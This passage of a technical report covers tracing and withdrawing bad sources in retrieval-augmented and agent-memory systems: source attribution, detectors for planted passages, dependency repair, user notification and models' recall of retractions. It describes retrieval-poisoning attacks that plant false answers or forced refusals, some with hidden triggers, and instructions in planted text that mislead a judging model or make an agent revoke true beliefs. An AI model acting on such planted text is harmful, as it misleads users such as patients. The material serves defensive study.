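$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change that passage *i* makes over every order in which the passages can enter the prompt. In the clinic's case, A changes the answer only if it enters before B, which happens in half the orders, so A and B get one half each and the other passages get nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison for duplicated agents: scores computed by removing one agent at a time collapse, while a reasonable division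 gives each duplicate an equal share.

Calculating each source's share exactly requires all 32 subsets of five passages, or 1,024 subsets of ten. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs less computation because it has a model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then calculates the shares from those scores. But like a citation, these scores measure whether a source supports the answer, not whether it caused it. *ContextCite* (2024) removes text and measures the effect on the answer, but this takes 32 times as much computation as the original answer and may fail when several sources contain the same information.

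Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long reports in which, for example, a sentence restates a figure from a chart. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the location that a benchmark listed as the evidence, but not when they hid every known copy. These percentages are rough because the test had only 25 to 32 questions per model.

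Yuan and colleagues add that no combination of removals can reveal which copy the model read. That doesn't matter much to the clinic, which has to deal with both planted passages anyway.

### Methods for tracing planted text

Removal tests cover only the passages in the logged prompt, but the corpus may hold more planted text ranked just below the top results. If the operator deletes A and B, two more planted passages could take their place in the prompt.

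RAGForensics, developed by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, searches repeatedly for the passages that caused a wrong answer. It retrieves the top passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again until it has a full set of passages that don't. The researchers tested it on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. It missed at most 3.2% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of good ones.

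RAGForensics did much worse in a later test by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a team with many of the same members. It missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages on two question sets when tested against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer, some of them with hidden triggers. The team suggests that instructions in those passages misled the model judging them.

Their own method, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of, say, five texts. It then answers the question from each block in turn, and stops once half of the blocks it has tried do not produce the wrong answer. If only the first block is poisoned, it stops after two blocks, with ten candidates. Each candidate gets three scores:

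- how similar its vector is to the question's
- how well a small open model can predict the question after reading the candidate
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the candidate and the question

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the candidates into two clusters, and treats the one with the higher average as planted. In the main tests, with 100 wrong answers for each attack and question set, it missed at most 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of good ones. It also did well against attackers who knew the method and against the two-passage attack about Apple's CEO.

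There are two reasons for caution. The tests used five planted texts per question, and many of those texts contained the question or closely matched it. In earlier studies, this kind of clue made some filters look better than they were, and two of RAGOrigin's three scores are higher for texts that have it. The clustering also always produces a suspicious group, even if nobody planted anything, so the operator should first rule out an error from the model's training. With 20 good candidates per report, a 3% false-positive rate would mean about six wrongly flagged texts in every ten reports.

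Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, take a different approach, called TRACE, which runs before the model answers. Their method measures how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage pushes the model toward starting an answer such as "Yes, the answer is:". If *x_i* is the vector for token *i* and *y* is that opening, the token's influence is

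$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2$$

This is the size of the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the token's vector could change the probability of *y*. TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage and looks for any that recur across several passages. It then repeats the test with each recurring phrase in place of *y*, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur. The recurring phrase is often the attacker's answer, so the operator can search for it.

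At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned sets of passages and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate was 39% when at least three good passages supported the right answer, although that test had only 17 questions. Like the filters that look for similar passages, TRACE can flag good passages as an attack because they agree, and it will miss a single planted passage.

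The methods need different records and access:

| Method | What it needs from the log | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removal test | Question, answer, exact prompt, model version and settings | The same model |
| RAGForensics | Question and wrong answer | The corpus, its retriever and a judging model |
| RAGOrigin | Question and wrong answer | The corpus, its retriever, the answering model, a judging model and a small open model |
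| TRACE | Question and retrieved passages | A model whose internal calculations the operator can read |

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the current corpus. RAGOrigin still worked after the researchers added ten relevant texts per question, but neither method can find a web page that its owner has deleted. The operator needs the logged text to trace an answer to a deleted page.

Cui and Liu hide parts of a passage to find the words that caused the wrong answer. If someone has slipped one false sentence into an otherwise good article, the operator can then remove that sentence and keep the rest.

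### Linking each claim to its passage

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, only one of them false. Tracing the error is faster if the system recorded which passage supports each claim as it wrote the answer. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that ordinary logs list an agent's searches and downloads but not which passage supports which claim. They propose judging a system by how many claims are linked to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the system shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes.

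To check a link, a second model reads the claim and the passage and decides whether the passage supports it. Many links fail, and Rasheed and colleagues cite a test in which deep-research systems' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. One reason is that similarity search finds passages on the right subject whether they support a claim or refute it. A link that passes shows only that the passage supports the claim, so the operator needs a removal test to establish that the passage caused the claim.

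Showing the links to users is unlikely to be enough. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that marked unsupported claims in a model's answers. They trusted the model less than with ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much when editing it. Software should therefore run the checks and hold back claims that fail.

### When several agents share the work

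In a deep-research system, one agent may search, another take notes and a third, the orchestrator, write the report. A false sentence can come from any of them or from a source. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, start with a faulty sentence in the report and compare it with what the orchestrator had received. They look for four errors:

- The input does not support the sentence.
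- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although its input did.
- The sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything it relies on.

If they find none of these, they move back to the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeat the test, until they find an error or reach an original document. This requires a log of every agent's inputs and outputs, along with the documents as the system fetched them.

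Researchers traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports from AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, to the orchestrator. Yet in a separate sample of each agent's work, the note-taking agents made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. This is partly because many notes never reach the report. The method also works backward from the report and stops at the first error, so if the orchestrator drops a citation, the method attributes the error to it even if an earlier agent invented the claim. Its results matched those of human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences, so a person should confirm any individual case.

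Hirsch and colleagues studied sentences with faulty citations, but an operator could use the same procedure on a false sentence whose citations are correct. If every agent passed the claim on accurately, the trace will end at an original document, which is then the most likely source of the error.

### Finding other documents from the same origin

A user's report of a wrong answer about eye drops leads the operator only to documents that affect that answer. The same attacker may have planted text about other medicines that no user has reported yet. After finding one bad document, the operator can use the intake record to see what else came from the same account, website or crawl. The operator should also search for the false claim in several wordings, because copies may have come from other sources.

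A shared origin is a reason to review a document, but not proof that it is bad. If an attacker took over an employee's account last week, the files the employee uploaded last year are probably fine. The operator can discount the other documents from that origin while someone checks them, then withdraw any that fail, along with everything the system built on them.

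## Withdrawing a source and everything stored from it

When a journal retracts a paper or an operator traces a planted page, deleting the document leaves everything the system stored from it in use. An agent's memory can hold many entries derived from other material. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six agent memory systems on sources that someone had deleted or corrected, or that a software change had made obsolete. The systems' ordinary update routines left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available, and over 92% of the agents' later actions relied on invalid information.

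### The procedure

To find a source's dependants, a system needs derivation links, which record that it used one item to make another. With these links, a withdrawal has five steps:

1. Mark the source as withdrawn, with the reason, and stop retrieving it.
2. Follow the links to everything made from the source, then to everything made from those items, and block all of it.
3. Recompute each blocked item from what remains, starting with the items closest to the source.
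4. Check each result and release it if it passes. Keep the others blocked, along with anything that needs them.
5. Record what changed and why.

The system blocks every affected item before it starts repairs because repairs take time. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that a request arriving partway through could combine a corrected fact with an old summary. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, skipping the block roughly halved the repair time but left every affected item in use until the repair finished.

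The check in step 4 matters more here than in ordinary software. *MemShift* (2026) points out that databases and program-building tools benefit from this kind of procedure because their rebuilds are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. A language model may write a different summary each time and add a new mistake. Weak checks miss many of these mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the false-pass rate was 88.6% for a check of format alone and 29.8% for a check of task performance alone.

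An operator should also expect to lose some material permanently. After deletions, attempting every possible repair restored only 24.6% of the candidates for repair in one set of tests and 5.5% in another. Repairs often failed because the item could not be made without the deleted source.

### Truth maintenance and provenance formulas

The idea of storing reasons so that a program can take back its conclusions dates from the 1970s. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, described a component that records the justifications for a program's beliefs and uses them to keep those beliefs consistent, and he gave a fuller account in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). When the program gives up an assumption, it reviews the beliefs that depended on it. It keeps those that have another sound justification and drops the others, but doesn't start believing the opposite. The program can also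 use these records to trace a belief back to the exact assumptions it rests on, as Doyle (1977) had pointed out in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) later introduced a compact way to write such justifications for the results of database queries. Each result carries a formula made from its sources, in which multiplication joins sources that are all needed and addition joins alternatives. To withdraw a source, the system sets its value to 0 and the value of every remaining source to 1. If the formula then equals 0, the result has lost its support. Green and colleagues listed this use, which they call deletion propagation, among their reasons for studying provenance.

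### A worked example

Suppose a system has four sources on a blood-pressure drug:

- s1 is a trial in which the drug lowered blood pressure by 10 points.
- s2 is a large study showing that a fall of that size prevents strokes.
- s3 is an independent trial that counted strokes among people taking the drug.
- s4 is a trial in which an older drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points.

The system has stored two claims from these sources. Claim A is that the drug prevents strokes, which follows from s1 and s2 together or from s3 alone. Claim B is that the drug lowers blood pressure more than the older one, which needs both s1 and s4. Then a journal retracts s1.

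| Claim | Formula | Value without s1 | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prevents strokes | s1 × s2 + s3 | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 | Keeps the claim and cites only s3 |
| B: works better than the older drug | s1 × s4 | 0 × 1 = 0 | Removes the claim |

Claim A should no longer cite s2, which is still a sound study but does not cover this drug. When a user asks about claim B, the system should answer that it has no reliable comparison.

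Formulas also work for longer chains. If a stored recommendation rests on claim A and a guideline s5, its formula is (s1 × s2 + s3) × s5, which still comes to 1. If a journal later retracts s3 as well, claim A has to be withdrawn, and so does the recommendation.

Suppose the system had stored only a flat list of sources for each claim: s1, s2 and s3 for claim A, and s1 and s4 for claim B. If it removes every claim that lists s1, it loses claim A unnecessarily. If it keeps every claim that still has a source, it keeps claim B based only on a trial of a different drug. No rule using only these lists would solve the problem, because a claim that needs both s1 and s4 has the same list as a claim that either one could support alone. Green and colleagues give an example with two query results that both list the sources r and s. One can come from r alone and the other from s alone, so losing r removes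 only the first.

Chae and colleagues describe a published repair method that follows the rule of keeping anything with a surviving source. It skips any memory with at least one untouched premise, so it leaves in place wrong conclusions that depended on several premises together.

A system that records only the sources whose individual removal would have changed a claim can also miss claims that need correcting. It would record no sources for claim A, since the claim survives the loss of any one source. If journals then retracted s1 and s3, the system would have no link from them to claim A. In Chae and colleagues' tests, recording sources this way left 14% to 17% of the conclusions built on a wrong fact uncorrected.

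Two further mistakes can leave a claim in place after its support has been withdrawn. One is circular support, which Doyle's method has to rule out. If an agent writes a note based on s1, then a second note based on the first, and later cites the second as support for the first, each note still appears to have a source after s1 is withdrawn. Software can avoid this by starting every derived item at 0, raising an item to 1 only when items already at 1 support it, and repeating until nothing changes. The other mistake is counting a copy as an alternative source. If s3 turned out to be a second report of the patients in s1, the formula should contain s1 in place of s3, and withdrawing s1 would remove claim A too.

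### Where the links come from

A database can write these formulas automatically because it carries out each step itself. A language model's summary doesn't show which passages the model needed to write it, and a log of the prompt only lists the passages the model was given.

A flat list is still useful for finding everything that might need repair. The system can then regenerate each item from the remaining passages to decide whether to keep it. Where a formula exists, the system can use it to avoid regenerating items that would have survived anyway.

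Chae and colleagues tested whether a system could work with fewer links. They had a model link each conclusion to the stored facts it judged to support it. In the longest chains, these links led to only about half of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact, but that half included 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. The same number of randomly chosen links led to about two thirds of the wrong ones.

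The model's choice worked because it nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion. While those facts hold, changes to others can't overturn it. If any of them fails, the system has to recompute from all the original facts, including unlinked ones. Choosing links this way avoided about half of the recomputing. But with one model, the selection used about 100,000 tokens per test run and saved about 2,500, whereas ordinary software logged links in under two milliseconds. The tests also used yes-or-no facts and fixed logical rules, so they don't establish that a model can choose links well for a free-form summary. For now, it makes sense to log links to everything in the prompt.

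Losing even a few links does a lot of damage. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use after the repair. With 5% missing, 61.8% did. This is because one missing link hides everything beyond it. If an item can be reached only through a chain of *n* links, and each is missing with probability *q*, the chance that a withdrawal fails to reach it is

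$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With 1% of links missing, that is about 10% for a chain of ten links and 18% for a chain of twenty.

Some stores have no links from a source to the items derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent which condenses its memories into summaries may already have lost the record of where they came from. The system then has to search for items that might depend on the source and check each one. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the tracing method of the same name, does this in two stages. It first gathers a broad set of items that might be affected, then a verifier checks whether the new information rules out using each one. For example, if a traveler changes destination, a recommendation for the old destination is ruled out, but a later chat about trains doesn't affect the itinerary.

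A search like this misses items that share few words with the source. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether deleted facts could be worked out from what remained in agents' memories. Facts that follow from a chain of relationships were the easiest to recover in 12 of 16 configurations, possibly because the records in the chain don't resemble the deletion request. If a store without links is small, it is safer to rebuild all of it from sound sources than to search it.

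### ReTree: repair during a search

*Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTree, a system that repairs an agent's notes while the agent is still searching. Each search adds a node to a tree. The node holds a summary of at most 140 words, the new facts with their sources, a history of revisions and a link to the node before it.

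Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where a company's chief executive was born. The first search wrongly identifies Alice as the chief executive, the second finds that Alice was born in country X, and the third finds X's capital. A fourth search then finds a page that names Bob as chief executive.

A model first compares the new fact with the most relevant stored ones. It can propose a repair only if the new fact and a stored one give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same thing at the same time. In a second call, the model reviews the history of earlier changes and confirms the repair only if the new fact has better support, which helps stop the agent from switching back and forth. ReTree then returns to the node that introduced Alice, replaces the fact and its source, rewrites the summary and deletes every later node on that branch. The search resumes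 from there with Bob.

ReTree deletes all the later nodes because its tree records only which search followed which, not whether a later fact depended on Alice. Some of the deleted facts may be correct, and the agent may have to find them again. Yang and colleagues accept this because keeping a contaminated fact would be worse. That is reasonable during a search that lasts a few minutes, but in a store built up over years it could delete a lot of correct information, since most of the downstream memories in Chae and colleagues' main experiment were still right.

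The test covered 2,149 questions from four public sets, with a model of 8 billion parameters and live web search:

| What the agent keeps | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its full history | 30.1% |
| A flat list of facts, replacing only the refuted one | 40.4% |
| One report, rewritten after each search | 40.9% |
| ReTree's evidence tree | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement over the full history probably doesn't come from repair, because the flat list achieves 10.3 of the 13.9 points. The flat list uses the same conflict detector and length limits as ReTree, so the remaining 3.6 points are the best estimate of what structural repair adds. That estimate may be too high, because ReTree repaired its tree in only 9.6% to 17.5% of runs, depending on the question set. Repair would have to raise accuracy in those runs by at least 20 points to explain the whole gap. All runs also used a single random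 seed. ReTree made 7% to 11% more model calls than the flat list.

These runs test contradictions that an agent meets while searching, not retraction notices. A notice withdraws a result without supplying another value, so it wouldn't normally trigger a repair under ReTree's rule. An operator could reuse the tree and the repair steps but would need a separate trigger, such as the status check described earlier.

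### Repairing each kind of stored item

The index is easy to repair, provided the system deletes the passage's vector as well as its text. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) includes a deletion mode that removes only the raw text and leaves the old vector and any summary in place. Copies can also survive in backups, unused parts of database files and, in one version of the memory tool mem0, a history table that stores the text of each deleted memory. These copies matter if the law requires erasure, but for a withdrawal they matter only if they can return to use. An operator who restores a backup should therefore reapply every withdrawal made since the backup was taken.

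Cached answers are nearly as easy to remove. The system deletes each one whose prompt contained the source. If someone asks the question again, the system generates a new answer, and only that reply is slower. If the cache doesn't record which sources each answer used, the operator has to clear all of it.

Rebuilding a summary takes at least one model call, plus a check. The system should write the new summary from the remaining passages in a fresh prompt, since a model that edits the old one may keep conclusions that depended on the withdrawn trial. Telling the model about the retraction in the same conversation is not enough, because models often fail to reassess the remaining evidence, as Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*.

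When there are many summaries, the system can rebuild the most valuable first and leave the rest blocked. Zhao and colleagues' method weighs each item's value against the work needed to repair it, and rebuilds an item only if it also rebuilds whatever that item needs. It restored over 91% as many items as a full repair would, with 57% to 76% of the work.

Knowledge graphs take more work because one document can affect many parts of the graph. If each fact has its own formula, the system can remove the source's support and keep any fact that other documents still establish. It then has to regenerate the summary of every group that contained a removed fact. The amount of work depends on how many groups the document affected, and a single review article could affect dozens. If the withdrawn document was also the reason for treating two names as the same person, the system has to separate them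 again and reassign their facts. Few of the tools that Allu examined let users delete a document, so many operators would have to rebuild the whole graph.

How much of an agent's memory needs repair after a correction depends on how its conclusions are supported. In tests by Chae and colleagues, most conclusions survived a correction when several facts independently supported each one. But on a public set of lookup questions in which each answer leads to the next, 94% to 100% of the downstream memories changed when an earlier fact did, so on chains like this a system might as well recompute everything.

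In 38 cases where a stored intermediate step was outdated, one model's accuracy was 55.3% when it kept the step, compared with 92.1% when it stored no intermediate steps. Removing the outdated steps restored the original accuracy. In 24 cases where the stored step was still valid, storing it made almost no difference to accuracy. An agent may therefore do better not to store results it can easily work out again.

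An agent may have acted on a false memory, for example by placing an order. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such actions as dependants of that memory too. When the system revokes a belief, it lists the actions that followed from it, marks the reversible ones for cancellation and records the others as irreversible. The system only logs the cancellation, so somebody still has to carry it out.

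### Telling people about answers already delivered

A delivered answer is the only dependant of a source that an operator can't block. The operator has to find the answers whose prompts contained the source and generate each one again without it. If the trial was in the prompts of 2,000 answers, this takes about as much computation as answering 2,000 questions, and more if the operator repeats each run to allow for ordinary variation. Software can compare the claims in the old and new answers and send staff only the ones that differ.

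The operator should then contact a user if the new answer differs on a point the user might act on and acting on the old answer could still do harm. For less serious changes, the operator can put a correction beside the old answer for the user to see on their next visit. If only the citation changes, updating it is enough.

Under this rule, the operator should immediately message the patient who read that twelve drops a day were safe, without waiting for the reruns, because the possible harm is so serious. Someone who asked whether the blood-pressure drug prevents strokes needs no message, because that claim still stands. A doctor who asked last week which of the two drugs works better should get a message, but a student who asked the same question a year ago for an essay could just get the note beside the answer.

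People may stop reading warnings if many are irrelevant, so it's better not to contact everyone about every retraction, even though that would be simpler. The message should also do more than announce a retraction, since RetractoBot's emails had no significant effect on citations. It could read: "A journal has retracted the trial behind this comparison. We have no other reliable comparison of the two drugs, so please don't choose between them based on our earlier answer."

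Anonymous users are harder to reach, although a public page of corrections will help some of them.

### Who may trigger a withdrawal

Anyone who can trigger a withdrawal can remove a sound source and everything built on it, so this power needs limits. A first response that is easy to reverse can require less evidence. In the table, "quarantine" means keeping a source but blocking it and everything built on it from ordinary answers.

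| Who or what reports the problem | What the system does at once | What makes the withdrawal final |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's notice or retraction database | Confirms the record, then withdraws the source | The confirmed notice |
| A member of staff | Quarantines the source | A second person's agreement if it has many dependants |
| A user who reports a wrong answer | Opens a case | A person's check after tracing |
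| A tracing tool or the agent itself | Quarantines one document for a fixed period | A person's check |
| Text inside a retrieved document | Looks up the official status | Whatever the lookup confirms |

An attacker could use even quarantine to keep a good source out of use for weeks, so a user's report should only open a case, and an automatic quarantine should expire unless a person renews it.

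MemTX settles conflicts between stored claims partly by authority. A claim from a source with more authority replaces one from a source with less, and if two sources have equal authority, MemTX holds the newer claim until a person decides. But a task that began before a correction arrived can't overwrite the correction afterward, whatever its authority. A retrieval system needs the same rule, or a slow import that began before a paper was retracted could restore the paper's old status.

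MemTX also prevents the agent from changing its risk settings, so a compromised agent can't lower them, but it does give the agent a tool for revoking stored beliefs. An operator whose agent reads untrusted web pages should limit that tool to quarantining beliefs, because a planted page could otherwise cause the agent to revoke a true one. Revoking a belief in MemTX also revokes every belief derived from it. In the worked example, revoking s1 would remove both claim A and claim B.

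### Quarantine, records and reversal

The operator should quarantine a source before deleting it, even when the evidence is strong, because they may need the text to trace other documents from the same origin. The old text can also correctly answer a question about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney address should no longer affect restaurant suggestions, but it is still correct if the user asks where they used to live.

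PACMI gives each memory one of four labels (active, needs verification, historical only or superseded) and never deletes the original text. On 300 test questions it made 3 errors, compared with 11 when changes didn't spread to dependent memories. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had supplied the derivation links themselves. PACMI also lets memories that need verification appear in current answers at a lower rank, but after a retraction it is safer to block them until they are rechecked.

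The record of a withdrawal should include the notice or other evidence, who approved it, every item the withdrawal affected, and each item's text before and after. *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) illustrates why these details are worth storing. Two researchers kept a shared wiki for a project in which software answered questions about companies from their websites. The wiki recorded that the software had answered all 20 questions in each of two experiments. One researcher then noticed that the software had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. The team had saved every reply, so the researcher could recount without rerunning the experiments, and the totals fell to 14 and 12. After a fix, both rose to 18.

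The wiki still contains the original claims of 20 out of 20, alongside the corrections. Moreira and Sweet prefer this to overwriting because later readers can learn from the mistake. Keeping both works for people who read whole pages, but a RAG system might retrieve the old claim without the correction. The old version should therefore stay in the log, outside the searchable corpus.

Sometimes the withdrawal itself is a mistake, as when a notice is forged or a register has matched the wrong paper. One way to reverse it is to restore the system's memory to an earlier state. *MemTxn* (2026) treats a change to memory as a single unit, even if it alters many records, so that a system can recover that state completely. This works well if somebody spots the error within minutes, but after a month it would also undo everything sound that the system had learned since.

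The second way is to restore the source's value to 1 and recompute its dependants. Suppose the retraction of s1 was an error, but a journal has since retracted s4. Recomputing gives claim B a value of 1 × 0 = 0, so it stays out. Putting the old text back would have restored the claim. Recomputing is easier if the system has kept the old versions. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a design in which stored versions never change and a movable tag marks the current one. If the recomputed claim matches an old version, the system only has to move the tag to that version.

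A reinstated paper's text may have changed, so the system should add the new text as a separate source and leave the old one withdrawn. If the new version of s1 reports a fall of 5 points, the system should not restore claim B, since the older drug achieved 6. It can cite the new version for claim A only if s2 also covers a fall of that size.

Users who received a correction should be told if it is reversed, under the same rule as before. A patient who stopped taking a useful drug because of a forged notice needs to know about the reversal as much as anyone needed to know about the original correction.

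Some text can't stay in quarantine indefinitely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records, and suggests shortening retention periods and removing particular fields. The operator can usually still keep the document's internal number, its hash and the reason for the withdrawal. The system can then use the hash to reject an exact copy if someone uploads one.

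## When the model itself still holds the withdrawn claim

After an operator has cleaned the corpus, caches and stored memories, a withdrawn claim can remain in a conversation in progress if the system fetched the source earlier in it. The claim can also remain in the model's weights if the training data included the source or anything that repeated the claim. Either can lead the system to tell a doctor that a drug works when the only trial supporting that answer has been withdrawn.

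### Withdrawing evidence in mid-conversation

Within a conversation, the obvious remedy is to tell the model that the source no longer counts. Park and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question from a set of evidence, received a message withdrawing part of that evidence, and answered again. The withdrawal changed the correct answer in half the cases and left it the same in the rest, because the remaining evidence still supported it.

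In the simplest of the four tasks, the model must pick whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. If the user then withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice, because 9 is the highest score. In the other three tasks, the model must work out where a person is after a series of movements (bAbI) or whether a statement follows from given premises (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows average accuracy.

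| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Same, with brief reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% on the choice task overstates the models' ability. A model that abandons its earlier answer after any withdrawal will get many of those cases right without rethinking anything. Some of the models' written reasoning suggests this happened. In one case, candidate S still had the top score of 837 after losing priority, but two Gemma models dropped S altogether and chose X for having "the highest score at 774". In a ProofWriter case, a Qwen model wrote that a statement could not be derived and then answered "False" instead of "Unknown".

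When a source is withdrawn, a RAG system could mistakenly remove a claim that an independent trial still supports, or deny a claim that only lacks evidence.

Asking for brief step-by-step reasoning helped a good deal, but telling the models to reconsider helped little. In a test on five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, and a general request to be careful raised it by 1.4. Extra training worked much better, with average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points on the task the model was trained on. But training on the choice task improved the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so a builder would need training examples close to the system's real questions.

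Accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the answer to the choice task should stay the same, the largest Qwen model was right 97.8% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter version was right only 17.1%. Even the largest scored only 40.8% on FOLIO and 28.2% on ProofWriter. Park and colleagues did not test the larger models behind today's leading assistants, which may do much better. Builders can check their own model by testing it on cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay the same.

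### Starting again on clean evidence

Telling a model to ignore a source leaves the source in the prompt. The model then has to identify which sentences the instruction covers, keep them and its own earlier output from affecting the new answer, and still use everything else. A fresh run on cleaned evidence is easier for the model because the system has already removed the withdrawn material, as in truth maintenance. In the example above, the new prompt would contain three scores and no priority, and the model would only have to find the largest number.

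Park and colleagues kept the original conversation in all their main experiments, so the advantage of a fresh run is an inference. It's also unclear which part of the old conversation causes the errors. When they limited the models' access to their own previous answer, accuracy on the choice task rose by only 0.9 points in cases where the answer should stay the same.

Other studies, however, support removing old text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates, much like a chart that lists a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and asked for the latest values. With 46 items to track, accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, and many of the wrong answers were old values. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier updates made little difference. Larger models did better. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget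 Last* (2026), earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested, and over 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. A single retraction would cause far less confusion than hundreds of updates, but these results are a reason not to rely on telling a model to forget.

A model's own earlier answers can also lead it into errors. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for a different method. The model copied over a setting that didn't belong and introduced a bug when the old code was in the prompt, but got the new version right when it wasn't. Across the conversations, replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often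 worked as well as keeping the full text. Deleting everything, including what the user had said, made the replies much worse.

A fresh run should therefore keep the user's messages and leave out any of the model's answers that drew on the withdrawn source, along with any summaries of those answers. Combining the user's messages into one request may help further. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance dropped by an average of 39% across six tasks when users revealed their requirements over several turns instead of all at once. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that frontier models still show this gap.

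The system should also check the user's messages, because they may repeat the bad claim. If a patient has written "since the limit is twelve drops, can I use them before bed?", the false limit will be in the new prompt even after the system has removed the planted page. The system should put the verified limit next to that message and tell the patient about the correction.

Restarting has a cost in long conversations. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, point out that it throws away what the assistant has correctly worked out about the user's needs and may lead to the same mistake again. They offer a method called Loci for removing only the faulty interpretations. For example, a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m. When the user rejects the flight it proposes, Loci gives each recorded interpretation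 *i* a score:

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

Here *b(x)* is the probability that the user wants flight *x*, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if interpretation *i* allows that flight and 0 if not. The score is therefore the probability that the interpretation rules out the flight the user wants. Loci deletes interpretations with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps the rest. In free-form conversations on four subjects, it reached the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the strongest alternative.

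A retraction identifies which source failed, so the system has less to work out. It can drop every conclusion it has linked to that source, check any doubtful ones with the user, and keep details that came from the user, such as an allergy.

### Models' unaided knowledge of retractions

A model that learned the claim in training can repeat it even in a fresh conversation. It might hedge if it had also learned of the retraction, but Thelwall found that this knowledge is rare. The test used 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. This was meant to give the models the best possible chance of knowing about the retractions.

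Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B denied the retraction in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%. Combining the models wouldn't help much, because they tended to recognize the same articles. All three missed 125 of the 161 articles, so a system that flagged an article when any of the models recognized its retraction would still miss 78%.

False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall also asked the three models about 34,070 sound articles from eight journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models together made 28 false claims of retraction and 48,803 correct denials. Given full texts, they made 55 false claims, but about half of the replies gave no usable answer.

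By the odds rule described earlier, a "no" from one of these models multiplies the odds that a paper has been retracted by 0.82 to 0.88, so it provides almost no reassurance. A "yes" is much stronger evidence and justifies an immediate lookup. The model's explanation is unreliable even when its "yes" is correct. For example, Gemma correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but attributed the retraction to data fabrication, while the journal's notice cited problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

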